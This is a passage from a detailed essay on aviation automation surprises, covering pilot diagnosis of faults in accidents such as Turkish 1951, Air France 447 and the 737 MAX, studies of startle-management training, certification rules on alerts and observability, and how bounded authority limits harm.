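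The flight also had five pilots in the cockpit, three of them captains, according to *Qantas Flight 32* (Sullivan, 2010). One captain was training to assess other pilots, and another was supervising that training. The flight is therefore weak evidence about what an ordinary two-pilot crew would manage.

Extra pilots cannot be the whole explanation. The third pilot on Turkish 1951 noticed the altimeter fault but was passing a message to the cabin crew when the speed became critical. The captain of Air France 447 returned to the cockpit after about 90 seconds, when the aircraft was already falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute, and he had not seen how it got there. More people can share the work of diagnosis only if the aircraft stays safe long enough. Designers should therefore be more concerned with how soon pilots must understand a fault than with how many systems it affects.

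### How often do automation surprises happen?

Accidents are a poor guide to ordinary flights, so researchers have also asked pilots about their experience. For *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts surveyed a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots, who each experienced about three automation surprises a year on average. Fewer than 10 percent of the reviewed cases led to an undesired aircraft state, such as a wrong speed or flight path.

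Together, these figures imply that a pilot gets into an undesired state through an automation surprise at most about once every three years. For an airline with 5,000 pilots, that could mean up to 1,500 such events a year, or fewer if both pilots on a flight count the same one. Most would end harmlessly. The survey therefore supports the view that automation regularly confuses trained pilots, but nearly always without harm.

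Pilots may not be able to diagnose the cause of unexpected automation behaviour. When researchers asked 202 airline pilots to explain five such events, between 19 and 86 percent gave a complete and correct answer, depending on the event. Pilots with more flying experience did no better.

In *Models of Automation surprise*, De Boer and Dekker used a field survey to compare two explanations of automation surprises. The first is that an individual pilot has failed to keep an accurate picture of the automation. The second, which fitted the data well, is that surprises are part of how people and machines jointly make sense of a changing situation. If the second explanation is right, telling pilots to pay closer attention will not remove surprises, because even a careful pilot may learn that something is wrong only when the aircraft does something unexpected.

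Pilots can report only the surprises they noticed and remembered, so surveys miss the rest. If the Turkish Airlines autothrottle had recovered by itself ten seconds before the stall warning, the crew might have had nothing to report. But surveys can include events that accident files leave out. In *Recovery from startle and surprise*, Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025) questioned 239 airline pilots about using a method for managing startle and surprise in service, where events were not staged.

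Official reviews have also credited pilots with preventing trouble. PARC, a committee that advises the FAA, set up a working group with an industry safety team to study how crews manage the flight path on modern aircraft. The group analysed safety and operational data and produced 29 findings and 18 recommendations (PARC, 2013). *Safety and Automation in Aviation*, a slide presentation that cites the group's report, lists among its lessons that pilots and controllers mitigate risk "on a regular and ongoing basis". This is a fair reason not to judge pilots from accidents alone, but a designer also needs to know how often pilots do this, and the phrase doesn't give a rate.

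### Smoke from a protective device

A more recent problem on the 737 MAX shows how regulators still combine design changes with reliance on pilots. In June 2025, the NTSB issued recommendations about the engines' load reduction device, which activates after serious damage such as the loss of a fan blade. On Southwest Airlines flight 554, a bird entered the left engine and smoke filled the cockpit. The smoke quickly dissipated when the first officer pulled the engine fire switch, which closed a valve and stopped more contaminated air from entering, according to AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Warns of Smoke Risk on Boeing 737 MAX*.

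The pilots had to connect the smoke with the engine and know which switch would help, although they did not have to understand the device. The NTSB therefore urgently asked the FAA to make sure airlines told their pilots about the hazard and Boeing's revised instructions. It also wanted regulators to require a software change that, according to FlightGlobal, should prevent the smoke or limit how much gets in.

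This resembles the response to the first MAX accident, when the FAA described the MCAS failure to pilots in writing. That approach may work better here because smoke is hard to miss, the remedy involves one switch, and the pilots can soon see whether it has worked. But they may have to act just after take-off, when an engine has failed and they can barely see the instruments. The software change matters because one crew's success is little evidence of how others would do in those conditions.

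### The missing denominator

Researchers usually can't calculate how often pilots fail to handle a fault, because they don't know how often pilots handle it successfully. Accident investigators begin with the failures, and a crew that recovers may mention the event to a mechanic, file a report or do nothing.

The Turkish Airlines investigation is unusually informative because the Dutch Safety Board gathered several counts of the same problem.

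| Count | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| False heights in flight data from the accident aircraft | 10 months, 1,143 flights | 148 |
| Radio altimeter faults reported for that aircraft | 14 months | 16 |
| Turkish Airlines flight safety reports that mentioned the problem | 2008 | None of 550 |
| Boeing's estimate of false heights without a failure warning, all 737 Next Generation aircraft | 2008 | 456 |
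| Reports to Boeing of false heights that affected automatic flight | 2008 | 15 |
| Reports to Boeing of the autothrottle wrongly entering its landing mode | 2008 | 2 |

One aircraft recorded about a third as many false height readings in ten months as Boeing estimated for the whole fleet in a year. The counts do not use identical definitions, but either that aircraft had exceptionally many false readings or the estimate was far too low. The Board found that at other airlines, too, the flight data contained several times as many false readings as there were pilots' reports. Many false readings had no effect that a pilot could notice.

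Two other crews had also had the same autothrottle problem on the accident aircraft in the two days before the crash. At London Heathrow on 23 February, the pilots disconnected the autothrottle after four seconds. At Damascus the next day, the landing mode stayed active for 94 seconds and the speed fell 16 knots below the selected value, but the crew recovered and landed. Neither crew recorded the problem, because it could not be reproduced on the ground or had not recurred on the return flight.

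The Board learned of four more cases later in 2009, all of which ended safely. Those pilots took over the throttles within ten seconds, and the speed never fell more than four knots below the selected value. This is good evidence that crews can deal with the fault, but Boeing had by then sent every 737 operator a notice about the accident, so these pilots may have been watching for it. The six safe landings and one crash don't establish a failure rate of one in seven, since investigators heard about most of these events only because of the crash.

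Counting more incidents that pilots handled safely raises pilots' success rate but doesn't make the aircraft safer. The 737 Next Generation fleet flew about 44 million hours from 1999 to 2008. If false heights occurred throughout at the rate Boeing estimated for 2008, there would have been about 2,500 of them before the crash. If the true number was ten times higher, about one in 25,000 led to a crash instead of one in 2,500. Passengers faced the same risk in both cases, because there was one crash in 44 million hours. That rate is more than 20 times the limit for catastrophic failures, although a single accident can't establish the rate precisely. A design that exactly met the limit would have had about a 4 percent chance of at least one crash in that time.

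Failures of diagnosis can also go unnoticed when the aircraft lands safely. Before Air France 447, the airline, Airbus and the authorities knew that ice could block speed probes. The BEA found that they considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and the known events had not caused large deviations from the flight path. They had not noticed that crews repeatedly failed to use the procedure. Those flights ended safely because the fault was brief and the pilots kept the aircraft roughly level, but each one appeared to support the assumption that crews would follow the procedure.

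Flight recorders could help establish how many faults occur in total, since they capture faults whether or not anyone reports them. Turkish Airlines already had the recordings that revealed the 148 false heights, but it did not use such data as a primary source for maintenance. Recordings show when a pilot moved a switch, but not whether the pilot knew why it was the right one. To find that out, somebody has to ask the crew soon after an uneventful landing, when there is usually no investigation.

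## Can training make pilots reliable at diagnosing surprises?

Most of the pilots in these accidents and experiments had the training that airlines and flying schools normally provide. If better training would make nearly every crew respond as designers assume, regulators could keep that assumption and manufacturers would not need to change their designs.

### The case for training

Practice clearly works for faults that pilots rehearse. In Landman's stall experiment, pilots who expected the stall began to respond after two seconds on average, well within the time a designer might allow. Memory items also reduce how much pilots have to diagnose. A pilot who has learned to use the cutout switches when the trim wheel won't stop turning doesn't have to work out what has failed inside the trim system. Well-practised crews probably also have more attention to spare, because flying and running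 checklists take them less effort.

Training is also quick to introduce. An airline can add an exercise to its next round of simulator sessions, whereas a new sensor has to be certified and then installed on every aircraft in service.

Pilots can master a training exercise without learning to recognise the fault. NASA found this when it gave airline pilots emergencies they knew, but in unfamiliar forms. Researchers have therefore tried making practice less predictable and teaching pilots a general method for handling any surprise.

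### Making practice less predictable

Researchers at Delft tested unpredictable practice on 20 airline pilots in a simulated light twin-engined aircraft. Each pilot practised engine and rudder failures 14 times in about half an hour. Ten always knew which failure was coming and met the same one several times in a row. The other ten faced a changing mix of failures, and at the start of each pair of runs they knew only that something would fail.

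In the main test, one engine gradually lost power and the rudder later became much weaker. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the group with predictable practice lost control. This is a large effect for half an hour of practice, but the test followed almost immediately and nobody checked whether the benefit lasted.

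The pilots with varied practice said they found the faults easier to understand, but they were no faster at naming the engine failure. Both groups took a little over 20 seconds. The test also drew on the skill they had just practised, flying with uneven thrust. As a check, the researchers gave both groups an unrelated fault, an airspeed indicator that slowly drifted. Pilots took about two minutes to identify it, with no significant difference between the groups. *Startle & Surprise Intervention Training*, a later Delft thesis (van Middelaar, 2018), concluded that varied practice helps with surprises related to the training, and that nobody yet knew how to prepare pilots for unrelated ones.

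### Teaching pilots to pause

A general method would be more useful to designers if it worked for any fault. NLR's *Startle Effect Management* describes one that the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR developed with the airline KLM for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Pilots use it only once the flight path is under control and nobody aboard is in immediate danger. They then take three steps:

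1. Push back into the seat, breathe slowly, relax the muscles and ask how the other pilot is doing.
2. Call out what they see, hear, feel and smell, without interpreting it yet.
3. Ask whether any information is missing or contradictory and whether their assumptions are right, then decide what to do.

The method is meant to stop pilots from settling on the first explanation that comes to mind, but it does not identify what has failed. The instructors gave no feedback on the technical side of each exercise because they wanted pilots to practise the method rather than solve the scenario. In Landman's terms, the method should make it easier for pilots to find a new frame, but it cannot supply one they have never learned.

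The method also starts too late to support the four-second assumption. A pilot has to bring the aircraft under control before taking the first slow breath, and for a fault like MCAS, regaining control may already require the right diagnosis.

NLR tried the training on 44 KLM volunteers, who spent an hour and a half in a classroom and about an hour practising in a simulator. Before the training, instructors observed 19 of them in a test scenario, and eight called out their observations before interpreting them. After the training, 16 of the 19 did so in a different scenario. This was the only statistically significant improvement NLR reported. The number who stayed calm fell from 17 to 15.

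The study had no untrained group for comparison, so some of the gain may have come from the change of scenario or from practice in the simulator. Instructors usually stopped the exercises before the pilots finished deciding what to do. The results therefore show that pilots can learn to gather information more methodically, but not that they then reach the right diagnosis.

### Better decisions, but no better diagnosis

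*The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots* (Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues, 2020) reports a more demanding test with 24 airline pilots. All heard a briefing on startle and surprise and flew the same five practice exercises. Twelve also learned a method called COOL: calm down, observe, outline the problem, and lead by making a plan and acting on it. Each pilot then flew a simulated light twin-engine aircraft alone on four flights with unexpected faults.

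The table shows how many of the 12 pilots in each group met some of the researchers' criteria.

| | Learned COOL | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Immediate flying** | | |
| Stopped the aircraft banking too far when one flap stuck | 8 | 12 |
| Kept up a safe speed afterwards | 7 | 11 |
| **Diagnosis** | | |
| Identified the flap fault | 7 | 7 |
| Identified cargo that had slid towards the tail | 0 | 0 |
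| Recognised a false stall warning | 11 | 11 |
| Reduced power within two minutes of the airspeed reading going wrong | 6 | 6 |
| **Later decisions** | | |
| Avoided extending the flaps fully with one stuck | 8 | 5 |
| Allowed a longer final approach with a false airspeed | 7 | 4 |

The two groups diagnosed the same number of faults, but the pilots who had learned COOL made better decisions, meeting 60 percent of the criteria on average compared with 34 percent for the other group. They seem to have become better at leaving a safety margin when they did not understand a problem. For example, no pilot realised that cargo had shifted, but five of 11 in the COOL group flew the rest of the circuit higher than instructed, compared with one of 11 in the other group.

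The COOL pilots' immediate flying was significantly worse, meeting 55 percent of the criteria against 78 percent. When the cargo shifted, the nose pitched up violently, and ten of the COOL pilots let it rise too far. Recordings survived for eight of the ten. Five of those eight had begun calling out instrument readings before they recovered, although the researchers had told everyone that flying the aircraft came first. While the aircraft was stalling, one took a deep breath and remarked that the nose was passing 30 degrees.

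Landman and colleagues suggest that the pilots may have been unusually keen to try a method they had just learned. The size of the harm is also somewhat uncertain. Van Middelaar's thesis on the same experiment reported no significant difference in how the groups responded to the initial disturbance, while the later paper combined several measures of immediate flying into one score. But even a small delay would matter to a designer, because the assumption about pilots mostly concerns those first few seconds.

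The Delft researchers then tried a shorter method that put flying first. In *Easy as ABC* (2023), Piras, Landman and colleagues taught "Aviate, Breathe, Check" to 13 airline pilots and compared them with 12 who had not learned it. In the cargo scenario, pilots rated the method more useful than an earlier group had rated COOL. The method had no significant effect on stress, mental effort or the one decision the researchers scored, whether to avoid the normal flap setting for landing. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers also did not score the pilots' immediate flying, so it is still unclear whether putting "Aviate" first prevents the delay.

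### Do pilots use the method when they need it?

Pilots generally like these methods. The KLM volunteers rated their training 8.3 out of 10, and 28 of the 44 said they would use what they had learned. About two months later, 18 answered a follow-up questionnaire. Nine had since been startled or surprised in flight, but only one of them had used the method to control the reaction. Seven respondents had used it in other circumstances and found it calming.

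A different method did poorly in ordinary recurrent training, the regular refresher sessions for airline pilots. In *Pilot Evaluations of a Non-Verbal Startle and Surprise Management Method* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2019), 38 airline pilots watched a video about the method and then flew a scenario in which they could apply it, but only 18 percent did so.

Longer experience with such training seems to help. A large European airline has taught a version of the NLR method since 2017, with classroom and simulator practice. In the survey by Vlaskamp and colleagues, 217 of its pilots had been startled or surprised in flight, and 85 of them (39 percent) had used the method. Most of the 85 found it moderately or very useful, though roughly one in ten said it had made their decision-making, awareness of the situation or confidence worse. Only 239 of the airline's approximately 3,500 pilots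 replied, and those interested in the method were probably more likely to reply.

Pilots often skipped the method because they felt an urge to act at once. The researchers call this the "startle paradox": the more stressful the event, the more a pilot needs to pause and the harder it is to do so. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues report ten earlier interviews in *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*. One pilot said they "acted immediately and forgot to think". Another crew paused and noticed a warning light they had missed.

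The interviewed pilots saw no real benefit in using the method for automation surprises. One thought that in about 90 percent of such cases pilots were fully aware of the situation but had expected the automation to do something else. In the larger survey, pilots rated the method more useful for a lightning strike or a failure without a clear cause than for an automation surprise. These are only opinions, but they suggest that a confused pilot often needs information about the automation more than a calmer state of mind.

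### What the rules require

Regulators have required training on surprise without waiting for good evidence on how to provide it. According to NLR, European airlines must cover startle and surprise in three kinds of training: cockpit teamwork training; evidence-based training, which uses safety data to choose what pilots practise; and upset prevention and recovery training, in which pilots learn to avoid and recover from stalls and extreme attitudes. Since 2019, US airline pilots have had to practise recovering from full stalls and upsets in a simulator, as well as flying by hand when airspeed readings are unreliable. The US rule lists manoeuvres, and the FAA covers surprise in its guidance on how to teach them.

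Upset training does not depend much on diagnosis. A pilot lowers the nose to recover from a stall, whatever caused it, so the training is well suited to accidents like Air France 447. It is less suited to a fault that keeps pushing the aircraft out of position until the crew switches off the right system.

According to Vlaskamp and colleagues, instructors usually explain upset exercises in advance, which largely removes the startle and surprise that the rules were meant to address. Instructors have a good reason to explain them, because pilots must learn the recovery so thoroughly that it becomes automatic, but that reason no longer applies once pilots have mastered it.

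### Training for the 737 MAX

Before the accidents, a pilot qualified on the previous 737 could move to the MAX after a short computer-based course, with no simulator session. The course did not mention MCAS. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep the training short, since simulator time is expensive for airlines. The House committee's staff reported that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

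When the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required pilots to train in a full flight simulator first. The exercises include a demonstration of MCAS, a runaway stabilizer that pilots must correct with the manual trim wheel, and a false angle-of-attack reading at take-off that makes the airspeed readings unreliable. Pilots experience the combination of warnings that the accident crews faced, and they feel how heavy the trim wheel can be, which the Ethiopian crew discovered in flight.

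This practice might well have saved both aircraft, but the FAA could specify the exercises only because the two accidents had shown what pilots needed to practise. Pilots can also know before a session which faults to expect, so success there doesn't prove that they would recognise the same faults on a routine flight two years later. Boeing also changed MCAS, so passengers' safety no longer depends on the training alone.

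### How evenly and how long does training work?

The effects of a single session fade quickly. At KLM, 71 percent of pilots used the breathing technique in the first test after the classroom lesson, but only 50 percent did at the end of the simulator session. NLR concluded that pilots would need regular repetition. Airlines would have to fit this into recurrent training alongside other required material, and NLR thought a course of more than four hours would cost too much for most of them.

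Most of the trials also involved Dutch pilots, many of them from one airline. About half of the KLM volunteers had been instructors, compared with around a tenth of airline pilots generally. These results may not apply to airlines with less simulator time or fewer experienced instructors. Manufacturers sell the same aircraft to both kinds of airline and do not control how they train their crews.

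A small share of poorly prepared crews can keep the overall failure rate too high. Suppose training brought 95 percent of crews to the failure rate of one in 10,000 that the hypothetical single-sensor aircraft needs, while the other 5 percent still failed once in 100. The overall rate would be about one in 1,700, roughly six times the required rate.

### Faults that nobody foresaw

As Bainbridge's argument implies, instructors can rehearse only the faults that somebody has foreseen, and designers can often change the design to address those faults. Training is therefore most valuable for known faults that designers are still working on fixing permanently or have no practical way to fix.

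When a fault is unforeseen, pilots have only general methods and what they know about the aircraft. The observer on Turkish Airlines 1951 did roughly what the KLM training encourages when he called out the altimeter failure, but the crew still did not know enough about the autothrottle to explain why the engines were idling.

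## How can automation show pilots what it is doing?

The crew of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 might have understood why their engines were idling if a display had shown that the autothrottle relied on the faulty altimeter. Designers could display such facts when pilots need them, so that pilots don't have to recall them from a manual under stress. Human-factors researchers use the term "observability" for how well operators can see what an automatic system is doing, why, and what it will do next.

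In *The "Problem" with Automation* (1990), the psychologist Donald Norman blamed problems with automation on a lack of feedback, not the amount of automation. One of his examples was a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in an outer engine over the Pacific in 1985. The autopilot kept the wings level by applying more and more control against the uneven thrust. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he recovered. Norman thought a human co-pilot holding the controls would have mentioned how far they had to turn them.

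Charles Billings similarly argued in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), written for NASA, that pilots cannot be in command unless they know what the automation is doing, and that they can monitor it only if it behaves predictably. He, Nadine Sarter and David Woods later put much of the blame for automation surprises on powerful systems that give weak feedback.

### Five things a pilot needs to know

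For a pilot responding to a fault, observability means having five pieces of information. The table compares what two crews could see.

| What the pilot needs to know | MCAS on Lion Air 610 | Autothrottle on Turkish 1951 |
|---|---|---|
| That the automation is acting | The trim wheel turned, as it also did in normal flight | The engines went to idle, as the pilots expected during the descent |
| What data it is using | No indication | No indication |
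| What it is trying to achieve | No indication | The word RETARD, the name of a landing mode |
| What it will do next | No indication that it would trim again five seconds after the pilot stopped | No indication that the engines would stay at idle as the speed fell |
| How to stop it | Cutout switches, but no alert pointed to them | A disconnect switch, but pushing the throttles forward was not enough |

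The Turkish crew could see more than the Lion Air crew, but neither could see which sensor the automation was using. A mode label doesn't show this. The label RETARD accurately described what the autothrottle was doing, but a pilot would still have had to work out why it was doing that 2,000 feet above the ground.

Certification rules on what automation must show pilots mostly cover its mode. The autopilot rule, § 25.1329, requires a display of the current mode, any mode waiting to engage and any change of mode. The position of a selector switch does not count as a display.

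At first, the FAA decided aircraft by aircraft what pilots must be told about their flight controls. Many newer airliners are fly-by-wire, meaning that computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces and may follow different rules after a failure. The FAA's *Electronic Flight Control System* (2014), a special condition for one such design, required a means of telling pilots about any mode that significantly changed or degraded the aircraft's handling. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) made this a general requirement, § 25.671(f). A companion paragraph requires the aircraft to indicate when the pilot's main controls are near the limit of what they can do.

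That indication can be something the pilot feels rather than a message. When the manufacturer De Havilland worried that the word "indicate" might exclude the feel of the controls, the FAA replied that its guidance already accepted tactile feedback. A pilot can learn something from a control column getting heavier, without having more text to read on a screen.

The new requirement on modes would probably not have helped the Lion Air crew. MCAS was part of the aircraft's normal handling, and a function can act on false data without any change of mode.

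The FAA's June 2026 proposal to modernise Part 25 does not appear to go further. *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (Ryan, 2026) lists changes to cabin layouts, emergency exits, lavatory fire protection and the controls for propellers and reverse thrust, among others, but none to control modes. *FAA Proposes Updates to Transport Airplane Certification Standards* (2026), a summary by the trade association NATA, concentrates on cabins. The proposal is partly intended to turn frequently issued special conditions into permanent rules, which the 2024 rule had already done for control modes.

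### One fault, many alerts

An angle-of-attack sensor on the 737 MAX feeds several systems. The stall warning, called the stick shaker, starts when the angle exceeds a threshold. The air data computer uses the angle to correct the pressure readings from which it calculates airspeed and altitude. MCAS uses it too. On the accident flights, one false reading therefore set off the stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude alerts. The NTSB described this as a general feature of highly integrated aircraft, in which each connected system registers the same failure and may produce its own alert.

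Most of these alerts were correct. The two airspeeds differed, and so did the two altitudes. The stick shaker falsely warned of a stall, but it responded correctly to the value it received. Each checklist was also a reasonable response to its own alert. But together the alerts looked like several separate problems, and none identified the sensor that had caused them all.

The crew that landed in Jakarta told investigators that they had carried out three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, altitude disagreement and a runaway stabilizer. Only the runaway stabilizer checklist contained the step that stopped the nose-down trim, which was the most dangerous symptom. A crew that started with either of the others would have been following instructions while the trim continued.

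This difficulty was known 22 years before Lion Air 610 crashed. In 1996, an FAA human-factors team quoted by the NTSB reported that the variety of secondary warnings in some aircraft could make it hard for pilots "to discern the primary failure". The team wanted better diagnostic tools.

### How an alerting system ranks messages

Rule § 25.1322 governs alerts. It divides them into three levels according to how soon pilots must respond:

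- a warning calls for immediate awareness and an immediate response;
- a caution calls for immediate awareness and a response soon afterwards;
- an advisory calls for awareness and may need a response later.

According to the FAA's *Warnings, Cautions, and Advisories* (2013), warnings and cautions must reach the pilot through at least two senses, for example by a light and a sound. Designers must rank them within each level where necessary. Pilots must be able to turn off the attention-getting part, unless another requirement makes it continuous. The same guidance recommends an alert when disconnecting the autopilot would leave the pilot with an aircraft that needs exceptional skill to fly, for instance because it is badly out of trim, which would cover a case like the China Airlines 747.

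The rule also requires alerts to give pilots the information they need to identify the problem and determine the right action. Pilots must be able to understand the alerts in all foreseeable conditions, including when several appear together. The text of the rule therefore already requires most of what the MAX crews lacked.

Most modern airliners have an integrated crew-alerting system. A computer collects messages from the whole aircraft and lists them on a central screen, with warnings first, then cautions, then advisories. On Airbus aircraft, the same screen shows the required actions and distinguishes a primary failure from the loss of other systems caused by that failure. Newer Boeing aircraft link each message to an electronic checklist. But on a 737, a master caution light and a small panel show the pilots only which group of systems to check. The pilots then find the individual light,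 usually overhead, and look up the checklist themselves.

An integrated alerting system can save pilots a lot of searching, but it can only link failures that its designers linked in advance. Air France 447 had such a system, and its messages listed the consequences of the lost airspeed data without naming the cause. Ranking alerts by urgency doesn't solve this either, because a stall warning belongs at the top of any list but can be false, as it was on the MAX flights.

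### The NTSB's case for diagnostic tools

In 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to go beyond ranking. It called for design standards for diagnostic tools that would make failure indications clearer and put them in a better order (Recommendation A-19-15). It also asked the FAA to require the tools on transport aircraft once it had those standards, and did not limit the requirement to new designs (Recommendation A-19-16).

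The NTSB had two main reasons for wanting the cockpit to direct pilots to the most important action. First, research and accident data indicated that competing alerts could exceed a pilot's mental resources and narrow attention, so that the pilot responded late or to the wrong thing first. Second, pilots of highly integrated aircraft often cannot tell from the alerts which action matters most. The evidence for these problems is stronger than the evidence that a diagnostic tool would solve them, because the NTSB did not cite an experiment in which crews with such a tool handled a fault like the MAX's better than crews without one.

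After Air France 447, the French investigation agency, the BEA, had made a narrower request. It wanted European regulators to study a dedicated warning that would alert the crew when the computers had detected a specific problem, such as inconsistent speed readings. The response was rated "partially adequate", according to the NTSB, and the recommendation was closed in February 2019, about seven months before the NTSB made its own.

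In 2024 the FAA strengthened one related rule, § 25.1309. The earlier version required "warning information" about unsafe conditions so that the crew could take corrective action, and the new one requires information that enables them to do so "in a timely manner". This gives regulators grounds to ask whether pilots can interpret alerts quickly enough, but it is not a design standard for diagnostic tools. The FAA listed four NTSB recommendations that the new rule was meant to address, and neither A-19-15 nor A-19-16 was among them.

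### The dispute over the later MAX models

The 737 MAX did not have to meet all of § 25.1322. A new version of an old design may keep some older features if updating them would be impractical, and in 2014 the FAA accepted Boeing's argument that this applied to parts of the alerting system.

After the accidents, Congress limited such exceptions. Under a law passed in December 2020, the FAA could not certify an airliner from two years later unless its alerting system distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped pilots prioritise their actions. As the deadline approached, Boeing was still awaiting certification of two versions of the MAX that lacked such a system, the short MAX 7 and the long MAX 10.

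Boeing argued that pilots who move between versions of the MAX are safer if every cockpit works the same way. The argument is serious because a pilot who has learned to look for a fault in one place may lose time if it appears somewhere else. The Allied Pilots Association, the union for American Airlines pilots, opposed an extension because it thought a modern alerting system would reduce confusion when several things go wrong at once, as they did on the accident flights.

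In December 2022, Congress exempted designs whose manufacturers had applied for certification before the 2020 law. In return, it required two changes to every version of the MAX. New aircraft must have them from one year after the MAX 10 is certified, and aircraft already in service from three years after.

The first change adds another source of angle-of-attack data, which a computer calculates from other measurements. With only two sensors, the computer can detect that they disagree but cannot determine which one is wrong. A third value can show which one is wrong if it is independent enough of the faulty sensor. The second change lets pilots switch off false stall and overspeed warnings. European regulators had already decided in January 2021 to let crews stop a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker.

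Being able to silence the stick shaker would help pilots, because a false stall warning slowed them in the Delft experiment even though they could safely ignore it. But a pilot who silences a genuine warning may stall the aircraft, so the switch is safe only if the crew diagnoses the warning correctly. The two changes therefore work best together, because the third source would help the crew decide whether the warning is false.

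For a fault like the one on the accident flights, this compromise may be better than an integrated alerting system that had no information about the sensors. An integrated system would help with a wider range of failures, such as an electrical fault that disables a dozen pieces of equipment. The MAX still has no such system, and the argument for leaving it out is that doing so keeps the cockpits alike.

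### Where alerts fail

*A Summary of Results from Technologies for Aircraft State Awareness Safety Enhancement*, by Feary, Mumaw and Billman, describes NASA research on alerts in 28 accidents and incidents in which pilots lost track of the aircraft's attitude or energy (its combination of speed and height). The researchers divided a successful response into four steps: the pilot notices the hazard, understands it, chooses the right action and carries it out. For each event, they looked for the step that failed.

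In 20 of the 28 events, the pilots' response failed at the first step. In another seven, the pilots did not understand the hazard or link it to the right action. In the remaining event, they chose the right action but performed it badly.

Many of the events involved more than one hazard, and the researchers counted 51 in all. In 16 cases there was no alert, and in ten more the pilots did not detect the alert. Pilots failed to identify the right action in 15 cases, nine of which involved a stall or an approaching stall. An alert might have helped in the 16 cases without one, but the argument for more information is weaker in the ten where pilots missed an alert, because the cockpit had already presented the information.

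Even a very noticeable alert can fail. In five events, the pilots seemed unable to take in a loud and persistent warning that they were about to hit the ground. Newer aircraft can also lack effective alerts. Of 22 aircraft that gave no effective alert for hazards such as low airspeed, eight were built after 2000.

Feary and colleagues blame part of this on how alerts were developed. Alerts for system failures are well integrated on most aircraft, but those for low airspeed, stall, bank angle and similar hazards were added piecemeal. Their analysis cannot show how often alerts fail, because nobody has published figures on how often crews respond to them successfully.

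The NASA team also drew up 41 questions for evaluating a cockpit display, including how well it directs attention and helps pilots understand the situation. They found that existing FAA rules did not cover every question. They recommended testing displays with realistic complications such as time pressure, distraction, symptoms that hide one another and effects that appear far from their cause. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS did not include the last of these.

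### Do better displays improve the response?

Pilots seem more likely to notice a warning on an instrument they are already reading. In the FAA's tests of instrument failure in real aircraft, pilots mostly missed a separate warning light, but they recognised the failure sooner when a flag appeared on the heading instrument. The flag may not explain the whole difference, because the pilots given the flag also had a second failed instrument to notice.

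A display can also show the pilot what is wrong or what to do about it. Sarter and Schroeder compared these options in a 2001 simulator study of icing, *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail can both make an aircraft stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite, so a pilot who confuses the two makes the stall worse. One group of pilots had a status display that showed where the ice was, another had a command display that showed how to move the controls, and a third had neither.

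Pilots handled the icing better with accurate displays than with no help, but worse with inaccurate ones, especially the command display. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays are the safer choice unless the system is perfectly reliable. This complicates the NTSB's proposal, because pilots under time pressure benefit most from being told what to do, but wrong instructions also do the most harm.

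On Air France 447, the flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot how to steer, disappeared and reappeared several times after the airspeed readings became unreliable. The BEA thought the flight director's commands might have encouraged the pilot flying to keep the nose up.

### The limits of observability

More information takes more time to read. The FAA recognised this in its 2014 special condition, which required pilots to be "suitably aware" that a control was near its limit. The FAA explained that this meant balancing nuisance against what the crew needs to know. If MCAS and every similar function had its own permanent display, pilots would spend most flights looking at indications that did not matter, and might well stop noticing them. Showing the information only when something unusual happens avoids this, but the designer must then specify in advance what counts as unusual.

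An automatic diagnosis can also lose pilots' trust through false alarms, even if it never misses a fault. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, and a diagnostic tool always detects it but also reports it wrongly once in 10,000 hours. In a million hours, pilots would see ten true reports and about 100 false ones. Pilots who had learned to doubt the tool would usually be right, but they would be slow to act on a true report. To make most reports true, the designer would have to cut the false ones by more than a factor of ten, which probably means adding independent sensors. With those sensors, the aircraft may have enough information to disregard a faulty one by itself.

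A good display also does not give the pilot more time. If an explanation of the altimeter fault had appeared on the Turkish Airlines crew's display only when the stall warning began, it would probably have come too late, but a minute earlier it might have saved the aircraft. On the original MAX, even a pilot who fully understood MCAS could not trim as fast as it did.

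## How can a design limit the harm when nobody diagnoses the fault in time?

Designers can give pilots more time to read a display and act, or make a quick response unnecessary, by restricting what an automatic system can do. This restriction, called bounded authority, limits how far, how fast or how often the system may act, so that pilots can still recover from a wrong action. The original MCAS limited each command but not their total, so repeated commands could push the stabilizer almost fully nose-down.

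### Ways to limit an automatic system

Designers combine several kinds of protection:

- The system can move a control through only part of its range.
- It moves the control slowly enough for pilots to notice and respond.
- After acting once, it cannot act again until conditions have returned to normal.
- It compares independent sensors and switches itself off if they disagree.
- The pilots can always overpower it with the controls they normally use.

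Comparing two sensors does not help if ice freezes both at the same wrong value. Limits on the size, speed and repetition of a movement still help because they apply whatever caused it, so they are most valuable for faults that nobody foresaw.

### How much time does a limit buy?

This example uses assumed numbers and does not describe a real aircraft. A sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours, and an automatic function then starts moving the stabilizer nose-down at 0.3 degrees per second. The aircraft is lost once the stabilizer has moved three degrees, so the pilot has ten seconds to stop it.

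The median pilot does so in four seconds. Response times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a geometric standard deviation of 2. This means that about two-thirds of pilots take between half and twice the median, or two to eight seconds. The chance that a pilot takes longer than *t* seconds is

1 − Φ(ln(*t*/4) / ln 2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ten seconds this comes to about 9 percent. The fault therefore kills about nine times in 10 million flight hours, some 900 times the limit of one in a billion for catastrophic failures.

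The table shows what happens if the designer changes the movement but not the sensor or the pilots.

| Automatic movement | Time available | Pilots who are too slow | Fatal accidents per billion flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 degrees per second, no limit on size | 10 seconds | 9.3% | About 930 |
| Half that speed | 20 seconds | 1.0% | About 100 |
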